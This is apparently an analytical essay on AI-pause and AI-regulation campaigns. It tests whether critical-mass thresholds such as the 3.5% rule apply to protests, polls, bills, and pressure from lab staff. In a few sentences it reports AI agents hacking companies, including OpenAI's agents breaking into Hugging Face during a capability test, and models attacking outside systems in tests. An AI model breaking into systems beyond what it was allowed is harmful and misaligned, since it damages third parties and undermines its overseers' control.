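| Stockholm, 5 December 2026 | Several hundred | Below 0.01% | More than 370-fold |

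For the American walkout to reach 3.5% of the population, each of 50 sites would have needed 240,000 people. The No Kings protests of March 2026 are a more realistic benchmark for a very successful walkout. Education International's *Educators join millions for day of mass protest against the Trump Administration* (2026) gives the organisers' figures of more than 8 million people at over 3,300 events, or about 2,400 per event. If the AI walkout had matched that average at 50 sites, about 120,000 people would have taken part, which is 0.04% of the population and about a hundredth of the number needed to reach 3.5%.

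We can't add these crowds together to measure support for an AI pause. Some people probably went to more than one London march, and the marches had different demands. PauseAI wants a pause, while Pull the Plug asked in February for legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Marchers in February told Transformer they were worried about data centres' use of water, AI companies copying artists' work, and human extinction. A law that left frontier development alone might satisfy many of them.

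### How fast the protests are growing

PauseAI's protests in Britain have grown quickly. Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch, told Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) that only two people came to the first one, in 2023. A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen.

If the crowd grew from 300 in February 2026 to 1,000 in November, it doubled about every five months. Eleven more doublings would take it past 2 million, so at that rate a march would reach 3.5% of the British population in mid-2031. If "hundreds" in November meant 500, the doubling time is about twelve months and the date moves to the end of 2038. Because a difference of a few hundred people shifts the date by more than seven years, there is good reason not to make a forecast from these figures. Growth also slows once a movement has recruited the people easiest to persuade. The smaller turnout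 that some reports suggest for December may only reflect a change of organiser.

Public interest rose most sharply in September 2026. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, after warnings from industry insiders and news stories about AI agents hacking companies. Irreplaceable has collected several of the warnings. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The same day, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) links Hubinger's warning to a protest outside Downing Street the following week.

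Miller said of that week that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". The protests didn't produce that change, but an organisation that already had a website and an upcoming event to invite people to could make use of it. If policy moved after September, the same incidents and warnings may therefore have driven both the policy and the protests.

The surge also shows that support can far exceed attendance. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, so even if everyone at the November march had been a new recruit, at most one in twenty of those who signed up would have attended. Some of them live far from London, and filling in a form takes only a minute.

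### Who has applied a threshold to AI

Very few AI campaign groups have set a numerical target. The clearest example is Stop AI, whose target is 3.5% of Americans. Others refer to critical mass without defining it, as da Rui and Fournes do for PauseAI.

PauseAI's British branch has described two ways it might succeed. Either 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby every member of parliament, or a million people march in Westminster after an AI disaster. Those numbers are 0.014% and 1.4% of the British population, so neither plan relies on the 3.5% rule.

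*AI Regulation Monitor*, a website that tracks American AI policy, uses thresholds explicitly. AI agents produce its content, and a person approves uncertain corrections. The site scores each campaign or law from 1 to 10 on six measures, including closeness to critical mass, and converts the total into a percentage. It labels those scoring 80% or more "ACT NOW". In one place it bases the critical-mass measure on the 3.5% rule, and in another on research supposedly showing that about 35% active participation sets off cascading change.

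Those two figures differ by a factor of ten, so a campaign with 5% of the population could be well past critical mass or far short of it. The 35% probably comes from the colour-choosing experiments of Andreoni and colleagues, since several of the site's other measures resemble factors they studied. If so, the site misstates the result, because in their model 35% is roughly the highest payoff threshold at which groups usually change, not the share of a population whose participation sets off change. Adding the six scores also assumes that strength on one measure makes up for weakness on another, but a campaign with a perfect score for its leaders may still have nobody in a position to grant its demand.

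### A march that waits for 100,000 pledges

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, is collecting pledges for a march on Washington. Signers promise to come if 100,000 people pledge. The campaign accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. Around mid-2026, before the surge of interest in September, a supporter urging others to sign put the total at a little over 1,000, or about 1% of the number needed.

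Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. A crowdfunding site works similarly, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target. The pledge likewise spares people a trip to Washington if too few others would join the march.

Granovetter's crowd of 100 shows why a conditional pledge can help. An ordinary cascade can stop at any gap in people's thresholds, as that riot did after one person. A conditional pledge only needs enough people who would take part at the trigger number. If the organisers of a peaceful march set the trigger at 50, the 50 people with the lowest thresholds can all sign and then start together. The march on Washington could go ahead even though hardly anyone wants to be among the first thousand, provided that at least 100,000 people would come to a march of 100,000.

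A pledge is weaker than a crowdfunding payment because nobody can enforce it. If one in five of 100,000 signatories turned up, the march would have 20,000 people, and those who came because they expected 100,000 might feel misled. Seeing 90,000 signatures gives people a reason to sign, but a total stuck at 1,000 suggests that the march will never happen. In Andreoni's experiments, faster news of what others were doing mostly discouraged people from going first.

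The organisers chose the trigger of 100,000 people as the point at which a march is worth holding, not as a prediction of what a march of that size would achieve. A hundred thousand people are 0.03% of the American population, less than a tenth of the share that marched for the Nuclear Freeze.

### Irreplaceable's plan for 2030

Irreplaceable, which called the October walkout, launched in August 2026. According to KQED, its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil-rights organisations and national labour unions. Eighteen groups joined its call for the walkout, including Public Citizen, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United.

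Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* gives a task for each year:

- In 2026, recruit people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children's use of AI.
- In 2027, bring unions, parents, faith leaders and consumer groups together behind a shared federal agenda.
- In 2028, press every candidate for office to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown".
- In 2029, push the new president and Congress to act within a hundred days.
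- By 1 January 2030, have binding rules in force.

The group speaks of "bringing millions of people into the fight" but names no percentage. The most specific turnout it mentions is "hundreds of angry people at every town hall" held by members of Congress who side with the industry. Having 300 people confront each of the 535 members would take about 160,000 people, or 0.05% of the population. That is far below 3.5%, and those people would be confronting politicians who need their votes.

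The plan depends heavily on the 2028 election and on AI still being a major issue then. It also allows three years for a law, although the group's slogan is "Freeze AI Now". If AI systems keep improving at the present rate, the systems the law is supposed to prevent may exist before it takes effect.

### What people tell pollsters

Public support is much larger than any of these crowds. How large depends on the question.

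In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question is fairly demanding because it includes the possibility that rules would slow development. But it doesn't specify by how much, and someone who would accept a delay of a few months may not accept a halt.

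In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a survey in which 64% of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position. The 64% includes both people who want proof of safety and control first and people who want a permanent ban, so Stop AI can't count all of them as supporters of its demand.

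Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* cites two more polls. In one, by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, 81% of voters agreed with a statement that described advances in AI as exciting but risky and ended, "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording encourages agreement, and a question that also gave the case for a single national rule would probably have got a lower figure. The other poll, by the Pew Research Center, asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. About three times as many chose not far enough.

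None of these questions measured how much AI matters to people compared with prices, immigration or health care. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned AI. Its importance to voters has very likely risen since, given the events of 2026.

As of 4 December 2026, the United States had no federal law regulating frontier AI (the most capable systems), even though public support for regulation had been far above 25% for years. This refutes the idea that a policy follows once a quarter of the public favours it. It doesn't count against the experiment by Centola and colleagues, in which the 25% never wavered and nobody had to pass a law. Committed campaigners are much rarer than supporters. Early in 2026, PauseAI's British branch had about 20 volunteers who gave it more than three hours a month behind the scenes,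 and perhaps another 100 who fairly reliably came to events.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

The AI industry's biggest early defeat in Congress came before any AI protest had drawn a few hundred people. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

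Campaign organisations did contribute. Child-safety groups, unions and AI-safety organisations lobbied senators, and musicians worried about AI imitations had an influential ally in Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the ban, and they would have done so to protect their own powers even without a campaign. Blackburn then withdrew from a compromise she had agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. After that the ban had no chance, and Cruz voted to remove it. The margin is therefore weak evidence of how strongly senators felt, and Blackburn's change of mind may have mattered more than the last 40 votes.

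The victory was not final, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Campaigners then tried to stop Democrats from agreeing to a new federal ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners announced more than 25,000 petitions to a commission that was expected to shape the party's position. Over 3,000 came from the districts of the commission's three co-chairs, so three of the House's 435 districts supplied about 12% of the petitions, roughly 17 times their share. Focusing on those districts is sensible for a campaign with limited numbers, but the petition count measures effort and doesn't show that the co-chairs changed their minds.

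States have meanwhile passed their own laws. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York approved a similar one that December. Advocacy groups sponsored the Californian bill, which is direct evidence that campaigners had influence. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill a year earlier after AI companies fought it. He then convened experts whose report shaped the new bill, which Anthropic endorsed. The industry's opposition probably helped to determine how much the law required.

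### Local fights over data centres

Opponents of data centres have won the clearest victories, because the decision-makers they face are few, local and easy to reach. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data-centre project after residents packed public meetings. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025.

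That total overstates what the opponents achieved. Most of it was for delayed projects, and projects also run late because they can't get electricity or financing. A developer turned away in one place can build in another, or find a way to build on the same site. The company behind the Tucson project then pursued it outside the city's jurisdiction. If demand for computing power is high enough, local victories may change where data centres are built without much reducing their number.

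Opponents don't always win locally either. At the December march in London, a speaker from the group Nijjor Manush complained that a government minister had overridden residents and the local council to approve a development in east London that includes a data centre. The 35 people who came by coach from north Devon were still fighting plans for a data centre near Great Torrington.

An opponent in Great Torrington told Socialist Worker that hundreds of people had joined public meetings. The town has about 6,000 inhabitants, so 3.5% is 210 people, and the campaign may well have passed that share if everyone who came to any of the meetings is counted. That doesn't make victory certain, because the planning decision doesn't depend on whether residents obey anyone. But it shows that a campaign's numbers can easily look impressive when measured against a small enough population.

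Local disputes also bring people into the wider movement. If 500 people marched on 5 December, the Devon group alone made up 7% of them. Its members were mainly concerned about water, the environment and the lack of consultation, and a planning refusal would resolve most of those concerns. Organisers campaigning for a global AI pause can't assume that such people will keep coming to marches after winning their local dispute.

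### Bills in Congress

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill is very close to what PauseAI has asked for since 2023. Campaigners may have helped by making the idea of a pause familiar and working out what a law could contain.

The October walkout and the warnings by Hubinger and Coxon could not have prompted the bill, which came seven weeks before the walkout and several days before the warnings. Irreplaceable probably didn't prompt it either, because it had launched only in August and Congressional staff usually take longer than that to draft a bill. A more plausible trigger than any public mobilisation is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. But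 Sanders may not have needed a trigger, because he already wanted to restrain the industry and had been calling for a moratorium on new data centres since December 2025.

Members of Congress have since put forward proposals with less drastic aims. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three: Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

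These proposals followed the insiders' warnings, the surge in sign-ups, the walkout and the midterm election campaign, all within about three months, so their timing can't show which of these mattered. Legislators' diaries, drafts and staff recollections might show it, as the Reagan administration's memos do for the Nuclear Freeze. A single member can introduce a bill, so a new bill is good evidence that campaigners have an ally but weak evidence that they are close to a majority.

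In Britain, too, the protests have produced more official attention than law. PauseAI complained in a February press release that the government had not even held a consultation on AI legislation. According to CiudadCCS, the House of Commons Library reported in October that Britain still had no law specifically regulating AI as a technology, although the government had raised the need for binding controls on the most powerful models. Anadolu Ajansı reports that a parliamentary human-rights committee has recommended an AI law and an independent regulator. The committee shares some of the marchers' concerns, but its job is to scrutinise risks to human rights, so it had a reason to examine AI even without the protests.

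### Changes at the companies

Campaigners have also pressured companies directly. In August 2025 PauseAI published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment on AI safety. Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A few months later it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. This is one of the better cases for the campaign's influence because the demand was specific and the company then met it, but the timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the change. Google may have intended to provide access to its next major model anyway, or embarrassing press coverage of the lapse may have prompted it. If the letter did help, it did so through about 60 well-chosen signatories, at a time when the group's protests attracted a few dozen people.

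The February march asked the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. PauseAI noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model reliably do what its developers intend). A campaigner could point out that about 1,000 people had marched for a pause nine days earlier, and that the company was now doing a small part of what they wanted.

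Nine days is very little time for a march in London to change a Californian company's training schedule, and Amodei had already argued for slowing down in September. Warnings from Anthropic's own researchers are a likelier influence, because the company can't easily replace those researchers and their resignations make news. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Executives have reasons to present such a decision as their own, so his statement doesn't rule out outside pressure, but there is no direct evidence that protest contributed.

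The delay was also small. Other research at Anthropic continued, and its competitors had not agreed to wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

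## Whether any threshold transfers to AI regulation or a pause

No AI campaign has come close to mobilizing 3.5% of a country's population, so nobody can test the threshold claims on AI directly. We can still assess whether each figure applies by asking what the researchers counted, what outcome the figure predicts, what would cause a sudden change at the threshold, how strong the evidence is, and how closely AI resembles the cases studied. Campaigners might claim that 3.5% of Americans in the streets would win a pause, that a committed 10% would turn public opinion, or that 25% would change norms inside AI companies.

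### 3.5% in the streets and an American pause

Stop AI and Chenoweth both count peak participation in one country. Twelve million Americans is a lot, but only about 50% more than organisers claimed for the largest No Kings protest.

Chenoweth's threshold predicts whether a ruler leaves power, which happens once, whereas a pause has to hold for months or years while the companies that obey it lose money and look for ways around it. The AI campaign's task is easier in one respect, because a government can grant a pause and stay in office.

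The reasons those campaigns succeeded also apply poorly to AI. Filipinos and black South Africans withdrew money and business that their opponents needed, and soldiers and police refused orders. Most marchers in Washington would supply nothing that a company needs to train a model. Twelve million people are about 7% of the American labour force, so a long strike by all of them would do serious economic damage, but a Saturday march would not. A crowd of that size would still frighten politicians who want to be re-elected, and it would be surprising if Congress did nothing. That is a reason to expect more from a bigger crowd, but not to expect a threshold between 3% and 4%.

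For the figure to apply to an AI pause, most of the 12 million people would have to want a pause, rather than fewer data centres or job protection. Officials would also have to believe they couldn't govern or win re-election without granting one, and a pause in the United States alone would have to be enough.

### Whose population counts

A pause in one country may not be enough, because the companies that make advanced AI possible sit in several countries.

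| Country | Role in advanced AI | 3.5% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chip designer Nvidia | 12 million |
| China | DeepSeek and other developers | 49 million |
| United Kingdom | Headquarters of Google DeepMind | 2.4 million |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips | 0.8 million |
| Netherlands | ASML, which builds the machines that TSMC uses | 0.6 million |

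PauseAI accepts that "we should not expect a local pause" and proposes two alternatives. One is a treaty. The other is to persuade Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, each of which has a near-monopoly, to stop, or to persuade a government with power over one of them to make it stop.

The supply-chain route is appealing because the Dutch figure is a twentieth of the American one. A halt at ASML would slow the growth of computing power over several years, but ASML's existing machines could go on making chips, and the chips already in data centres could go on training models. PauseAI is therefore too optimistic when it writes that the entire AI industry would pause if one of these companies did. The Dutch government already stops ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, so governments can control this supply. But the Dutch restrict these sales under American pressure, and the United States wants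 to stay ahead of China, which gives it a reason to keep the machines running elsewhere.

China is the harder case because the authorities don't tolerate independent mass protest, so no campaign there can set out to gather 49 million people. Whether China joins a pause depends on a small group of leaders and what they expect the United States to do. The Nuclear Freeze campaign faced the same problem with the Soviet Union, and the arms treaties came only after Gorbachev took power.

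### A committed 10% and public opinion

Polls suggest that American opinion has already largely turned towards regulating AI, which is the change a committed 10% would supposedly bring about. But most supporters don't see the issue as urgent. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The model of Xie and colleagues doesn't address urgency, because it represents whether agents hold an opinion but not how much they care about it.

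Opinion on a pause is less settled, so the model has more to predict there. Some of its conditions hold, since people talk to one another about AI and many probably have no firm view on a pause. But the model also makes persuasion very easy, because someone with the old opinion adopts the new one after hearing it twice in a row. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move a person from the 50th percentile of public opinion to about the 53rd.

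The 10% figure also assumes that nobody is committed to the other side. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, has raised more than $75 million according to its filings and claims $140 million. PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than 15 countries. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a pause could also cost many of its own supporters part of their pensions. However, the model only represents committed people, so it can't account for advertising or campaign donations.

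The 10% threshold would apply to an AI pause only if 34 million Americans kept arguing for one, committed opponents were rare, and a couple of conversations were enough to change most people's minds. A much smaller minority could still matter by basing their votes on the issue in close races.

### A quarter of the staff

The 25% figure fits AI companies better, because Centola and colleagues expect their result to hold best inside organisations. Some habits in a laboratory resemble the naming game because they are easier when colleagues share them, such as saying in a meeting that a model seems dangerous, or holding back a result until someone has tested it.

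The decision to train a model is different because executives make it, regardless of what most staff consider normal. Concern already seems to be common at the top. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If Marks is right, a norm of taking the danger seriously can spread throughout a company without slowing it down.

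The best available measure of how many AI staff might form a committed minority is the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, on the blog thezvi, reproduces a count comparing the first evening's signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

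| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share | Signatories needed for 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 1,392 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 2,619 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 2,555 |

These shares depend on who counts as a member of the group. If 400 of Anthropic's signatories belonged to a research staff of 1,500, they would be 27% of the researchers, although all the signatories are 10% of the company.

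Signing is also weak evidence of commitment. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the public list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), so some people evidently thought signing was risky.

Professional norms have sometimes changed with far fewer people. In 1974, eleven biologists published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers around the world largely complied until attendees at a 1975 conference agreed on safety rules. But only a few laboratories could do the experiments, public funders paid for much of the research, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet.

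The 25% threshold would carry over to AI only if staff could adopt the norm without permission and most of their colleagues were indifferent to it, rather than well paid to carry on as before. The committed people would also have to stay. If 100 of 1,000 employees are committed and 50 of them resign in protest, the committed share of staff falls from 10% to 5.3%.

### Who could withdraw cooperation

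Resignations may still matter as a form of defection, whose effect depends on how hard the people are to replace rather than on their share of the staff. AI employees have shown that they can pressure a company into reversing a decision. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was reinstated as chief executive within days. However, they were defending the company's leadership, and many had shares whose value depended on it.

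The 2018 protest at Google is a closer parallel. About 4,000 of the company's 85,000 or so employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, so fewer than 5% of the staff were enough to win both concessions. But Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

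The same article describes a newer letter on military AI, initially signed by more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI, or under 0.1% of Alphabet's workforce and roughly 0.4% of OpenAI's. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating for the Pentagon work that Anthropic had turned down on principle. Staff letters have sometimes changed a contract, but staff have not yet stopped a company from training a more capable model.

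Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is the clearest recent act of defection. Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". Marks and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with much of the criticism and kept their jobs. Staying gives them influence over safety work, but the company also keeps their labour. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* reports that tech workers in the United States are forming and joining unions. A union could make a refusal to work less dangerous for each person who takes part.

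The engineers will probably lose bargaining power over time. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. The more of the research AI does, the less a strike by researchers will disrupt the company.

Suppliers and customers could also withdraw, but there is less sign that they will. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML all earn more when AI companies expand. European supermarkets gave up GM ingredients because their customers gained almost nothing from them, whereas people who pay for AI mostly find it useful. Customers who leave one AI company in anger are also likely to switch to another. They can punish the first company for a particular decision this way, but they don't slow the industry.

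### When companies might tip together

Axios describes the race between the companies as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, no critical mass exists among them. In an invented example with two companies, each gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company gets more points by racing, whatever its rival does, so neither has a reason to slow down even if the other promises to.

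Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2 points, because it might cause a disaster or bring lawsuits. Each company then prefers to slow down if the other does. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Slowing down is therefore better once *q* passes 50%. This is a real tipping point, but it depends on how much the companies trust each other, not on the size of a crowd.

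Many people in the industry say they are in the second situation. The July letter says competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. If they mean it, a government could help most by giving each company a way to check what the others are doing. Protest might help by making it more expensive to race alone, for instance if it led to stricter liability.

Companies have taken only modest steps without such checks. After their models attacked outside systems in tests, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. But according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than any it had released.

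### Thresholds that do exist

Legislatures, treaties and ballot measures have thresholds that anyone can look up. Unlike the 3.5% figure, these thresholds have consequences set by written rules.

| Demand | Who decides | What the rules require | Whose cooperation it needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law in California | State legislature and governor | 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly, 21 of 40 in the Senate, the governor's signature | Developers, who must report honestly |
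| National licensing | Congress and the president | 218 of 435 votes in the House if everyone votes, 60 of 100 to end debate in the Senate, the president's signature | A regulator with the money and expertise to judge models |
| International pause by treaty | The United States, China and other governments | In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend | Every country that could carry on alone, chip makers, inspectors |

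A disclosure law requires less of everyone than licensing or a pause. Companies can publish a safety plan and keep building, so some will support the law, and one large state can pass it without waiting for the others. Licensing lets officials deny companies permission to build, which gives companies much more reason to fight it. It works only if the regulator keeps its staff and stays willing to use that power after public attention has moved on. A pause requires overcoming company opposition and sustaining enforcement in several countries at once.

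Treaties also show why the choice of countries matters more than the number. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines needed any 40 countries to ratify it, and took effect in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty banning all nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so it still isn't in force 30 years after it opened for signature. An AI pause would be closer to the test ban, because 40 countries without advanced AI couldn't pause its development.

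Signature requirements come closest to what people want from a critical-mass threshold. Campaigners needed 546,651 valid signatures to put a new law on California's November 2026 ballot, which is 5% of the votes cast in the previous election for governor and about 1.4% of the state's population. Reaching that number guaranteed a vote but not that the law would pass. In the European Union, the European Commission must reply to a petition with a million signatures spread over at least seven countries, but it can refuse the request.

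Even legal thresholds can change. The Senate could abolish its 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but campaigners would know about it the same day.

### From a bill to the senators who must move

Adam Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, will lapse with every other pending bill when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Schiff would then have to reintroduce it, and it would go to a committee. The committee's chair can decline to hold a vote on it, so a campaign that can reach only one senator should probably choose the chair.

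Suppose that it gets through the committee and a campaign has counted the Senate as follows. These numbers are invented.

- 34 senators support it and 12 lean towards it, which makes 46.
- 20 are undecided.
- 34 are opposed.

The bill needs 60 votes to end debate, so the campaign must keep all 46 supporters and win 14 of the 20 undecided senators. It asks the undecided senators' staff what the obstacle is. Nine offices say that voters in their state never mention AI, six worry that China would get ahead, and five object to the cost for companies in their state.

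Public pressure suits the first nine senators. Having 300 people in each of their states visit the senator's local offices would take 2,700 people, or 0.0008% of the population. But even if that won over all nine, the bill would have only 55 votes. A march of any size would do little to persuade the other six, who are concerned about China. The campaign also needs to address that concern, such as with an amendment that lets the president suspend the licensing rules if a rival country refuses comparable ones. If that satisfies all six, the bill will have 61 votes.

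If the president then vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take 67 Senate votes. Winning the last five undecided senators would bring the total to 66, so at least one opponent would have to change sides. The campaign should do this count for both the Senate and the House before deciding how many people to mobilise and where.

### The argument over building a movement

Both sides of the debate about mass campaigning could accept that count, but they disagree about whether a public movement makes those votes easier or harder to win.

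Writing for PauseAI, da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians already hear good arguments but lack a reason to act on them. They say a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed but could not act without public support. A movement would supply what they call a constituency, voters whom politicians can see and count and who will remember the issue at the next election. They also argue that an organisation must exist before a crisis, because there is no time to build one while people are paying attention. The surge of sign-ups in September 2026 supports this point, but it doesn't show that the people who signed up will influence a vote.

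In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht makes the opposite case, arguing that useful AI policy changes too fast for a mass movement. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would by now be demanding something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die. There is no comparable measure of whether AI risk is falling, so supporters may see a change of demand as a betrayal. People with more popular causes can also take over the movement.

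PauseAI's answer is to keep one simple demand and bind its local groups to it. Groups agree to common positions, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. These rules should help against a takeover, but they make Leicht's first problem worse, because rules that keep a movement from drifting also make it slower to correct its mistakes. Da Rui and Fournes say they would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged, but nobody can know in advance whether thousands of volunteers would follow them.

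Leicht also fears that organising will devalue existing support, because politicians care about 5,000 activists only as a sign of what many more voters think. In this view, senators took the opposition to a ban on state AI laws seriously in 2025 because it looked spontaneous, and they would have discounted it if campaigners had visibly paid for it. Butcher and Pinckney give a similar explanation of why governments discount Friday crowds. But the argument is stronger against hired crowds and form letters than against organising in general, because a constituent who attends a meeting has a vote no matter who invited them.

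The danger that extremists will discredit other campaigners became more concrete in April 2026, when police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht and Transformer draw opposite lessons, and one attack is too little evidence to tell which is right. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have not brought a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

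Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, like Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by working on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. This approach suits disclosure rules and laws against specific harms. It seems less likely to lead to a pause, because hardly any narrow group needs one to get what it wants.

### Starting from everyday harms

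Others want a broad movement built around different worries. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise. Existential risk, the danger that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

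Two of these researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes this kind of communication. Responding to a message takes much less commitment than attending a meeting. The test also predates the events of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies and researchers spoke publicly about extinction, so loss of control may now seem less remote.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that show up will shape the law. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab recommends learning from the climate movement's variety of tactics. The article also credits that movement with making a global problem tangible through local ones such as traffic pollution.

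Leicht replies that plenty of laws would satisfy people who want AI regulated without making advanced AI safer. This is a serious objection, and a campaign can check for the problem by asking which of its partners would leave once they got what they wanted. Independent testing before release could protect children from a harmful chatbot and also catch a model that helps people make weapons, so parents and people worried about extinction would both have reason to defend a law requiring it. An age limit for chatbots would satisfy many of the parents but do nothing for those worried about extinction. Transformer answers Leicht that existential risk is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so campaigners who care most about it have little to lose by joining a coalition. But joining could set back their own work if their few experienced organisers end up campaigning for a law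 that serves only their partners.

### Setting a target and tracking progress

A campaign can set a target by working backwards from the decision it wants and the date by which it needs it. It lists the people who will make that decision, finds out what is holding back those who might change their minds, and from that works out how many supporters it needs. In the invented Senate count, the campaign needed 2,700 people in nine particular states, together with an amendment. It should recalculate when the facts change, for example if two of the nine senators lose their seats.

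*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* rates legislators on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0 they know that serious people see a problem, at level 1 they are convinced, at level 2 they push for action, and at level 3 they do so even at a cost to themselves. By the essay's count, 40 members of Congress, or 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number has been doubling every five and a half months. At that rate it would exceed half of Congress in about 15 months. But those discussions put members only at level 0 or 1, and the author counts roughly three at level 3. A campaign that tracked only how many members had discussed the issue would greatly overestimate how close it was to getting a law passed.

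| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
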